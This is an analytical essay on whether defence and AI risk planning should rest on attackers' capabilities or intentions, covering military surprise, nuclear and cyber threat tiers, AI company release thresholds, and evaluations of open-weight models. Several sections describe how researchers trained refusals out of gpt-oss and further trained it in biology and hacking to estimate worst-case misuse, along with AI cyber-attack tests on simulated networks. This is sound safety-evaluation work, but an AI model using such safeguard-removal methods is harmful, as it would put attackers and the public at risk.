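On 4 October 2026 the Israeli chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, told his senior commanders that the army would prepare for a surprise war on several fronts. The army will now base its readiness on what enemies can do rather than on what it thinks they intend, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says*. It has more than doubled its forces on alert and in reserve, and will review its threat scenarios every six months.

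Gat objects to the general rule, although his list of surprises is among the best arguments for it. He thinks preparing against capabilities all the time would impose "an impossible burden", especially on a country that has enemies in several directions and relies on reservists. He wants every front to have the minimum defence needed to prevent collapse, with reinforcements when an enemy masses its forces. Zeira described this as Israeli practice in the early 1960s. Gat also wants Israel to keep looking for evidence of intentions. The one clear warning he knows of came before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the United States had information from inside the Kremlin. Ukraine's leaders refused to believe it almost until the end.

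Barnea objects to the cost of a larger standing army, which would take money from economic growth and civilian welfare. He recommends a matrix that scores the probability of an attack separately from its impact, so that officers who think an attack is unlikely still have to ask what would happen if they were wrong. This matrix would have justified the alert at dawn on 7 October. But he also mentions the argument that officers had underestimated the impact too, in which case the matrix might have given the wrong answer.

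LCRS Politica's *Israel Needs to Go on the Offensive, Boost Military Spending, Commission Urges* reports that the Nagel Commission, which reviewed Israel's defence budget, recommended spending nearly 7% of national output in 2025, up from about 5% before the war. Globes' *Nagel C'ttee calls for higher defense budget, avoids financing issue* gives the 2025 budget as 123 billion shekels, so the extra two points come to about 35 billion a year. The State Comptroller of Israel (2025) cites a central bank forecast that the war would cost about 250 billion from 2023 to 2025. As a rough estimate, if the extra spending entirely prevented such a war, it would pay for itself once the yearly chance of one without it exceeded 14%. Counting the dead would lower that threshold. But no budget could guarantee prevention, and much of the increase pays for other fronts and for rearming.

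In *This is the most important lesson the IDF learned from October 7* (2026), the military commentator Yossi Yehoshua points out that an army can rehearse surprise dozens of times and still face a scenario it never thought to practise. He also asks how long Israel can keep holding about 64% of the Gaza Strip, and with how many soldiers.

Some Israelis want to attack before a threat matures. In *Initial Lessons From the October 2023 War*, Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser, calls for Israel to treat preventive action and wars of choice as legitimate options. Israel National News' *IDF Chief* quotes Zamir promising to strike in advance anyone who "threatens to harm us and builds the capabilities to do so". His condition requires a threat as well as a capability, so officers will have to judge intentions again, and a mistake will do far more harm than a needless alert.

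### Build-ups that ended differently

Two Soviet build-ups show that counting divisions may reveal little about an adversary's intentions. In the summer of 1968, Soviet and allied armies gathered around Czechoslovakia, supposedly for an exercise, and invaded in August. In late 1979, American analysts watched Soviet units assemble near Afghanistan, but many doubted that Moscow would accept the consequences of a full invasion, which began at the end of December.

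A year later, again under cover of an exercise, Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak divisions prepared to enter Poland, where the trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule. On 7 December 1980 the White House announced that preparations for a possible intervention appeared to be complete. No invasion followed, either then or after a second scare in the spring. In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law with its own forces. Three days earlier Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, had told the Soviet leadership that Moscow should not send troops even if Solidarity took power.

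Troop counts alone could not have shown that the Soviet Union would invade Czechoslovakia in 1968 but not Poland in 1980. The outcome in Poland depended on how much Soviet leaders thought an invasion would harm Soviet interests, and on whether Polish generals would suppress Solidarity for them. American officials had concentrated on the more dangerous possibility, a Soviet invasion, and martial law surprised them even though a Polish colonel had given the CIA the plans for it. Still, the American warnings in 1980, along with the prospect of Polish resistance, may have helped dissuade Moscow from invading.

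Garthoff describes a longer false alarm. On 15 November 1950, within a few weeks of doubting an attack that did come, American agencies warned of a "grave danger" of war with the Soviet Union, which they expected to reach its greatest relative strength around 1952. In December they would not rule out that Moscow had already decided to start a war. Their worst-case estimates usually put a Soviet attack one and a half to two years away, and they kept pushing the date back. In January 1952 they finally judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a war deliberately that year.

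Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts had poor evidence about Iraq's capabilities and filled the gaps with assumptions about intent. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors had been absent since 1998. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and lied about his programmes, so analysts assumed that he still wanted such weapons and took missing evidence as a sign that he was hiding them. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. In 2004, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that most of the agencies' main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the evidence.

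An official who claimed in 2003 to be acting on Iraq's capabilities was therefore acting largely on a guess about its intentions. The overestimate also did much more harm than "over insurance", because the United States used it to justify a war.

### What a fair count would need

Gat expects the objection that his list is a biased sample. He answers that historians know twentieth-century wars too well to have overlooked failed surprises. Pakistan's air strike on Indian airfields in December 1971 is a possible counterexample. India expected it and had sheltered its aircraft, so the strike did little damage. But Gat could exclude it because the two armies were already fighting in East Pakistan.

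Even a complete list would show only how often attackers who try for surprise achieve it, but a planner looking at troops across the border needs to know how often such troops attack. Gat himself accepts that in many cases a build-up is just sabre-rattling and no war follows.

If his thirteen attacks came from twenty comparable build-ups, the chance that a build-up ends in attack would be 65%. If they came from 400, it would be about 3%, and his list of attacks would be the same. In the earlier worked example, the minor precaution was worth taking at any chance above 1.4%, and the major one only above 29%. The number of build-ups that didn't end in attack therefore matters little to a planner considering an alert at dawn or one more brigade, but it could change the decision for one considering permanent mobilization or a preventive war.

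To make a fair count, researchers would start with build-ups and select them by a rule that someone could apply without knowing what happened next, such as a certain number of divisions within a certain distance of a border. They would include Egypt's annual exercises and the crisis of 1960, when the Egyptian army entered Sinai without Israel noticing and no war followed. They would set a time limit within which an attack must follow a build-up to count. They would also record how each defender responded, since an army that goes home after its opponent mobilizes may have been deterred or may never have meant to attack. They could not treat every exercise as an independent case, because Egypt's many harmless exercises helped to disguise the last one.

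The closest thing to such a count may be the catalogue of military disputes kept by the Correlates of War project, founded by Singer, who also devised the threat formula. It covers cases since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and only about one in twenty became a war. But the catalogue includes many minor incidents, such as seizures of fishing boats, and omits build-ups that nobody treated as a threat. Large armies massed on a border probably led to war more often than that, but the overall figure cannot show how much more often.

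## How AI release frameworks rank attackers

Planners can decide how strong an attack a defence should withstand without knowing how often attackers will try. American nuclear regulators have worked this way since 1979, and cybersecurity officials later sorted attackers into tiers. AI developers use a similar method. They define most of their thresholds by attackers' skill or resources and assume that the attackers want to do harm, although intentions still matter in details such as how badly a state wants a company's secrets.

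### The attacker at the nuclear plant

American nuclear plants prepare for a "design basis threat", an imaginary attacker whose strength the government fixes in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines it as the "type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary" that a security system should protect against.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* lists the attackers' attributes. They have military training and know which equipment to hit. They carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, come by land or water in one group or several, and have help from an insider. Nuclear plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs and a cyber attack. The public text omits the number of attackers.

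Plant operators have to defend against this force "with high assurance", in the NRC's words. In 2005, Congress ordered that these defenses be tested at least once every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. In each test, a mock attacking force tries to break into the plant's vital area and simulate damage to its safety equipment.

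The regulation describes the attackers as "dedicated individuals, willing to kill or be killed". This sets intent to one in Singer's formula, so the plant's security manager does not have to estimate whether any such people live nearby.

The regulators did consider intentions when they defined the attacker. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*, they added the words about killing and being killed to cover suicide attacks. The same revision, in 2007, left out attacks from the air, although hijackers had flown airliners into buildings six years earlier. The design basis threat is therefore an upper limit that officials chose, and an enemy could physically exceed it. Bernis would have objected to the omission, but a plant operator who had to defeat every possible attack could never finish preparing.

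### Six tiers of hacker

Nuclear regulators needed to define only one attacker, but a defence ministry faces thousands of very unequal ones. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 report by Pentagon advisers, sorts them into six tiers. Attackers in Tier I run malicious code that others wrote. Those in Tier II write their own tools to exploit known weaknesses. Those in Tiers III and IV find weaknesses nobody else knows about, and differ mainly in the size and organization of their teams. Those in Tiers V and VI are states that can create weaknesses in well-protected systems, for instance by altering a product before it reaches the customer. Tier VI states can also use spies, bribery and physical access, and can run many such operations at once.

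The report's example of a top-tier operation predates the internet. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen altered IBM typewriters reached the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, where they transmitted nearly every keystroke to a Soviet listening post. American security officers had misjudged Soviet capability because they relied on a belief about Soviet habits, namely that the Soviets used only audio devices. Even after a tip from another country's intelligence service, about 25 engineers had to work six days a week, using X-rays, to find the alteration.

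An attacker's skill and money determine its tier, though some of the tier descriptions mention motives. Tier I attackers want to brag as much as to do damage, and Tier III attackers steal data to sell. The Defense Science Board also warned that an attacker's tier is hard to observe. Strong attackers use the simplest method that will work, partly to keep their best techniques hidden, so a crude fraudulent email may come from a first-rate intelligence service. States may lend their tools to criminal groups, which then become more capable than they would be with only their own skill and money.

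Intentions mattered much more to the Board in defending against attackers than in ranking them. It thought protecting every military system against the top tiers was neither feasible nor affordable, so it wanted the Pentagon to harden only a small part of its forces, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, and to deter the strongest states with the threat of retaliation. Terrorists and lone attackers might not be deterred, so ordinary defences had to stop them. Because deterrence works only by changing what an adversary decides to do, the Board asked for better intelligence on adversaries' intentions as well as their tools. It thought countering the top two tiers would be impossible without that intelligence.

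### Separate scores for capability and intent

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) has analysts score each attacker from 0 to 10 on capability, intent and targeting, rather than place attackers in a single ranking. Capability covers expertise, resources and opportunity. Intent covers how much damage the attacker seeks and how much it worries about being detected. Someone who defaces websites without caring who notices scores 0 for intent, while someone who wants to destroy an organization's core function scores 10. Targeting measures how persistently the attacker pursues a particular organization.

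The analyst uses these scores to estimate how likely the attacker is to start an attack. NIST tells analysts not to expect an attack if the attacker knows it lacks the means, sees nothing to gain, or is not pursuing the organization. The analyst then estimates how likely an attack is to do harm once it has started, which depends largely on the organization's weaknesses.

NIST leaves each organization to decide how to combine the two estimates. Suppose an analyst rates the likelihood of an attack starting at 2 out of 10 and the likelihood of harm at 8. NIST's five suggested rules give these results:

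- The higher of the two: 8
- The lower of the two: 2
- Likelihood of starting only: 2
- Likelihood of harm only: 8
- A weighted average, here with equal weights: 5

An analyst who considers only how likely an attack is to cause harm once started assumes that adversaries will start any attack that could succeed. This rule, one of five options NIST gives, applies the maxim of planning against capabilities rather than intentions. NIST expects organizations to choose a rule according to their tolerance for risk and uncertainty and to state which one they used. An organization may also create its own rule, such as multiplying the likelihood that an attack starts by the likelihood that it then causes harm. If scores of 2 and 8 stood for probabilities of 20% and 80%, multiplying them would give a 16% chance of a harmful attack, while any average would fall between 20% and 80%.

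Capability and intent do not always rise together, so it is awkward to rank attackers on a single scale. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, use the same three scores in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?* and note that many adversaries show a mixture of levels. For example, a foreign intelligence service might score 10 for capability and 0 for targeting a small hospital, while a former employee of the hospital might score 2 for capability and 10 for targeting.

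### RAND's five levels

In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranks attackers who might steal a model's parameters. RAND defined five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), each of which includes the abilities of those below it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions unchanged:

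| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Amateur attempt |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Opportunistic professional attack |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Organized crime or industrial espionage |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Standard operation by a leading state |
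| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, and the same attacker can mount operations at several levels. The most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The level a company faces from such a state depends on how much the state wants the company's model weights. Priorities also matter at lower levels, since OC2 includes the "lower-priority attacks" of hacker groups capable of more advanced operations.

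RAND defines the levels by the staff, time and money an attacker commits to one operation, and an attacker commits more to a target it values more. A security manager who asks whether to prepare for OC4 or OC5 is therefore asking partly about a foreign government's intentions. This is true even if, as RAND could fairly reply, the titles, including the words "top-priority", are only examples.

RAND also considered intent when judging the danger of particular methods of attack. Experts rated 38 methods, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, on a scale from 1 to 5 for each level. Each rating combined how likely the target was to have the weakness, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk. A state that could storm a data centre with soldiers but would not dare to therefore gets a lower rating for that method.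 RAND used these ratings when drawing up the defences it recommends for each level.

Each rating refers to a single operation, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If one operation had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 40% over ten independent operations and more than 99% over 100. To judge how safe its weights are, a company therefore needs to know how often attackers will try as well as their level.

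Insiders fit the scale worst. RAND put them in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although a disgruntled researcher has little money and a great deal of access. When a senior researcher becomes disgruntled, their intentions change but their capabilities stay much the same, so companies can't protect themselves from insiders by assessing capabilities alone. Besides limiting access, RAND recommends a programme to detect insider threats as a defence against OC3 attackers. For OC4, it adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and the vetting of investors.

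RAND's 2026 report extends this scale from weights to the techniques used to build models. It covers 44 methods of attack, six of them new, such as drawing secrets out of employees in conversation. Experts judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, because these methods depend on a defender's carelessness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework conditional. It sets out what a company would probably need to protect a given secret against a given attacker, but the company decides which secrets to protect and from whom. RAND thus gives no general advice to plan against the most capable attacker. The precautions at the top two levels include isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel, so a company would want some reason to think a state was interested in its secrets before paying for them.

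RAND's scale has little bearing on what happens after a company publishes the weights, since an amateur with $1,000 can then download what 100 professionals might have needed a year to steal. It would also rank people who might misuse a published model by the wrong skill, because it is based on how well they can break into a network. Someone who wants a biological weapon needs to grow and handle a pathogen, which a good hacker may not know how to do.

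### Thresholds for misuse

Companies describe misuse differently, using thresholds that state what a model would help a person of a given skill level do. A company whose model reaches a threshold is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic's original 2023 policy worked roughly this way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, says the policy defined capability levels with matching precautions, and that Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the precautions in place in time.

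By May 2025 the policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such weapons. It reached the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already had experts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two similar thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. For cyber attacks, OpenAI describes what the model can do, such as automating an attack from beginning to end, without specifying an attacker.

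The lower thresholds concern weaker attackers, which may seem backwards to readers used to the Pentagon's tiers. One reason for this order is that a model must be more capable to help an expert than to help a novice. Another is that there are many more novices than experts. The second reason matters only if some novices would try to make a weapon, so it depends on an unstated guess about what share of them would try.

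The table compares RAND's scale with the 2025 versions of the main company frameworks and with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Framework | Attackers it names | Where intent comes in | Weights published on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Five levels of staff, time, money and access | An operation's priority, and attackers' willingness to proceed | Outside its scope |
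| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with basic technical training; moderately resourced state programmes | Whether a state targets the company; vetting of trusted users | No separate threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices and experts for biology; none for cyber | Not in the thresholds | No separate threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources, for weapons of mass destruction | Only through "expected harm" | No separate threshold |
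| Meta, February 2025 | Low- and moderate-skill actors; high-skill actors | Not in the thresholds | No separate threshold |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Developers must name the attackers their security should stop | Left to the developer | The duty to secure the weights ends |

All the company thresholds that name an attacker define the attacker by skill or resources, and none measures how many such people want to cause harm. Google DeepMind's comes closest because it refers to additional expected harm, and calculating that properly requires estimating how many people will try.

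The rules about theft refer to targeting more openly. The middle of the three security standards in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, most insiders and states running broad, untargeted campaigns, but not attacks by states that specifically targeted the company. A state could therefore move out of the covered group by deciding to target Anthropic, even if its capabilities stayed the same. RAND's distinction between standard and top-priority operations has the same effect.

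Open-weight and hosted models may need different tests even when the same risk threshold applies to both. When a company hosts a model on its own computers, it can count filters and monitoring as part of the defence. Users of open weights can remove the safeguards, so a developer has to ask what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyber attacks, as a well-equipped attacker might, and compared the result with its usual "High" thresholds. Meta's 2025 framework also applies one rule to all its models. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, it is "high" risk, and Meta is not supposed to release it, with or without the weights, until it has reduced the risk.

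The EU Code treats publication mainly as the point when developers no longer have to protect a model's weights, since anyone can then download them. This duty applies to models covered by the Code's security rules, and it also ends if developers securely delete the weights. Developers must still assess what people could do with the model before releasing it.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which it describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). Its current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The company's actions can therefore depend on rivals' behaviour as well as the skill of possible attackers.

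None of these texts can show whether a threshold ever determined whether a company released a model. A company might hold back a model because it had reached a threshold, because it was too expensive to run, or because customers preferred another one, and its published framework would be the same in each case. An outsider would need the internal assessment, the date managers saw it, and some evidence of what they had planned before then to identify the reason. A company can also change its definitions between models. The risk reports that Anthropic now promises could supply some of this evidence if outside reviewers are allowed to see how the company made each decision.

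### Vetting users

A company that keeps a model's weights private can also choose who uses it. In September 2026 OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group and gave other customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly allowed the company to give trusted users a version with weaker safeguards if it relied on other controls instead, such as vetting and monitoring those users.

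Vetting gives a company evidence about applicants' intentions by checking who they are, who employs them and why they want access. The evidence is imperfect, since a spy can have a respectable employer and an honest engineer can later accept a bribe or lose a password. But the company can also monitor how people use the model and revoke their access. This resembles the inspections and small steps Jervis recommended to distrustful states.

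Even a mediocre check on applicants can remove most of the danger. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access to a model, ten of them want to do harm, and the check rejects 90% of those ten and 5% of everyone else. One dangerous person gets through instead of ten, but the check also turns away about 5,000 honest applicants. If the company publishes the weights instead, all ten get the model, and so does anyone else who wants to do harm but would never have applied for fear of being identified.

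Most people who pass such a check for cyber capabilities are security professionals. They know how to break into computers, so ranking users by capability alone would place them among the most dangerous, well above the amateurs who get the restricted version. Giving them the stronger model makes sense only if the company believes it has learned something about what they intend to do with it.

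## Tests of what a released model lets attackers do

A company that sets a threshold by what a model would let a novice or an expert do has to test whether its model has reached that threshold. Most testers give the model problems to solve and compare its score with those of human experts or other models. A few give the model to people and measure how much more they achieve with it than without it. Models with open weights are harder to test, because an attacker can alter them, and the altered version may be much more dangerous than the one the company published.

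### OpenAI's worst-case study

How often a model refuses dangerous requests is poor evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it, because the attacker can train the refusals away. OpenAI researchers examined this problem before the company published gpt-oss in August 2025. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), notes that developers of recent open models had used the published version's refusal rate to estimate possible harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was blunter in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, writing that the historical way to deal with the challenges of an open model was to ignore them.

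Wallace and colleagues therefore took the role of an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests and was otherwise about as capable as before, then trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking.

The assumed attacker is much more capable than the novice in OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology. The assumption is still reasonable, because one skilled person can alter a model and post the result for novices to download. People had already posted versions of several earlier open models with the refusals removed.

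The researchers compared their altered versions with three open models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", so a model that scored lower than o3 was presumably below "High" too.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. It answered long written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with web access. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as published, without web access.

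Extra training in hacking made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too early on a promising approach, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They thought a well-funded attacker could manage this when searching published code for flaws on its own computers, but that needing so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

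OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them, and they wrote that the results "contributed to our decision" to publish it. OpenAI says in the model card that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests. These statements are better evidence than any published framework that a test played some part in a release decision, but outsiders cannot tell whether a worse result would have stopped the release.

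METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed a draft of the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which allowed for improvements to the tests but ruled out a two-month trial with human participants. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They did not alter the rival open models as they had altered gpt-oss, so they underestimated what those models could do and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for the steps that an attacker would find hardest. The study is a serious attempt at a worst-case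 estimate, but the true worst case could plausibly be more dangerous.

The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it seems. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and in July it treated a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. So a model slightly weaker than o3 was only a few months of progress behind one that the company handled as dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues warned against relying only on marginal uplift and wanted developers to consider a model's absolute capability as well. Suppose each of ten open models raises an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point over the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal uplift, but by the tenth release the attacker's chance has risen by five points.

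### Novices in a laboratory

A model's excellent answers may still be of little use to someone new to laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of how much models help novices, run in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The other 76 had internet access with language models blocked.

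Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a harmless stand-in virus. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. Participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is very weak evidence about which group did better.

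Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with language models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the later tasks into 22 steps, that group was ahead at 21 of them.

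Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 novices in 100 would succeed without a language model, about 28 would succeed with one, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because the planned one had so little power, so it deserves less confidence than a planned result.

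Several observations suggest why the benefit was modest. The language models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the language models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the group with access to the models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

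The trial is also some evidence about gpt-oss. Its participants could use o3, which outscored the altered gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's biology tests, so gpt-oss would probably have given similar novices no more than modest help that summer. The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols, and are increasingly able to support laboratory work in real time. High scores did not lead to many completed experiments in Hong's trial, but still higher scores might. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

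### Intent fixed by design

Everyone in the Massachusetts trial had agreed to attempt the tasks for an hourly wage and a bonus at the end. The researchers were right to require this, because otherwise they could not have distinguished people who were unable to make a virus from people who did not care to try. But this design sets intent to one in Singer's formula, as the American nuclear regulation does.

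The trial therefore estimates the chance that a novice who tries will succeed. If five in 100 succeed without a model and seven in 100 succeed with one, the model adds two successes for every 100 people who try. To estimate the number of attacks, an analyst also needs to know how many people will try, which no trial of this kind can measure.

A model might also raise the attempt rate by making a difficult project look manageable. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that people with language models started more of the tasks. But these people had already committed two months to laboratory work, so their willingness to try another task is weak evidence that a model would lead someone to decide to make a weapon.

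A paid volunteer's motivation also differs from a real attacker's. Of the 153 participants, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the rules forbade the others to study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker could keep going for years and recruit a friend with a biology degree. On the other hand, participants did not have to buy equipment, find materials or hide from the police. The trial's success rates could therefore be higher or lower than those of real novices with the same tools.

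In a computer test, the tester tells the model to attack. UK government testers use a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the test measures what Smith calls gross capability. A model that completes it could attack a small, badly protected company, but the result doesn't show how the model would fare against a bank whose staff are watching for intruders.

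### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer who withholds a model keeps its capabilities from attackers only until someone else publishes a model that is as good. Several organisations have tried to measure how long that takes. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combined many tests into a general index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one rather than come within the margin of error.

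AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only cyber attacks. It tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the frontier. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release and reported the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The most recent figure, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

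| Test | Open model | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | Best on each day | Varies | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| General abilities (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
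| "The Last Ones" (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| "The Last Ones" (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | Not given | 6–7 months |

On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model at hacking at the time. AISI's headline range does not cover this result. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

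Open models may lag closed ones by more than Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and developers of closed models sometimes keep their best models to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that tests could overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve them badly.

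Even a lag of eight months would limit what one developer can achieve by withholding a model, and withholding what would be the best open model may achieve much less. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Its competitor Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July, and has since done so, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. British and American testers had found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). If Moonshot kept to its date, withholding GLM-5.2 would have denied attackers that model's level of help for about six weeks.

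Delay can still be valuable because, as AISI describes it, the lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar help. That time matters most after a sudden advance, such as the one AISI saw in April 2026 with two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI did not claim that open models would match that advance on the same schedule. Three months later, Kimi K3 was still well behind. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 browser tests, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while those models did so in about 20.

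The lag also depends on other companies' decisions. It is short because Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have kept publishing strong models, and it would lengthen if they stopped. A developer who argues that withholding a model is pointless because someone else will soon publish an equal one is predicting competitors' intentions. The prediction may well be right, given their record. But if every developer reasons this way, they all help make it true, including some who would have held back if the others had.

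### What a test at release has to forecast

A published model stays available for years, and attackers will use it with whatever tools exist at the time. A test before release measures what the model can do with the tools available then. The developer has to guess what it will be able to do with later tools, just as American analysts who could count existing Soviet launchers had to guess how many more the Soviet Union would build.

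Testers also have to guess how people will modify a released model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the model's own refusals in place and noted that anyone running it on their own computers can get round them. The joint test of Kimi K3 took place before the weights were public, so its results describe the model as Moonshot hosted it. OpenAI did test altered versions of gpt-oss. When it later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models derived from the originals, it judged that the earlier worst-case tests still applied because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. That reasoning is sensible for OpenAI's own changes but doesn't cover the changes other people will make.

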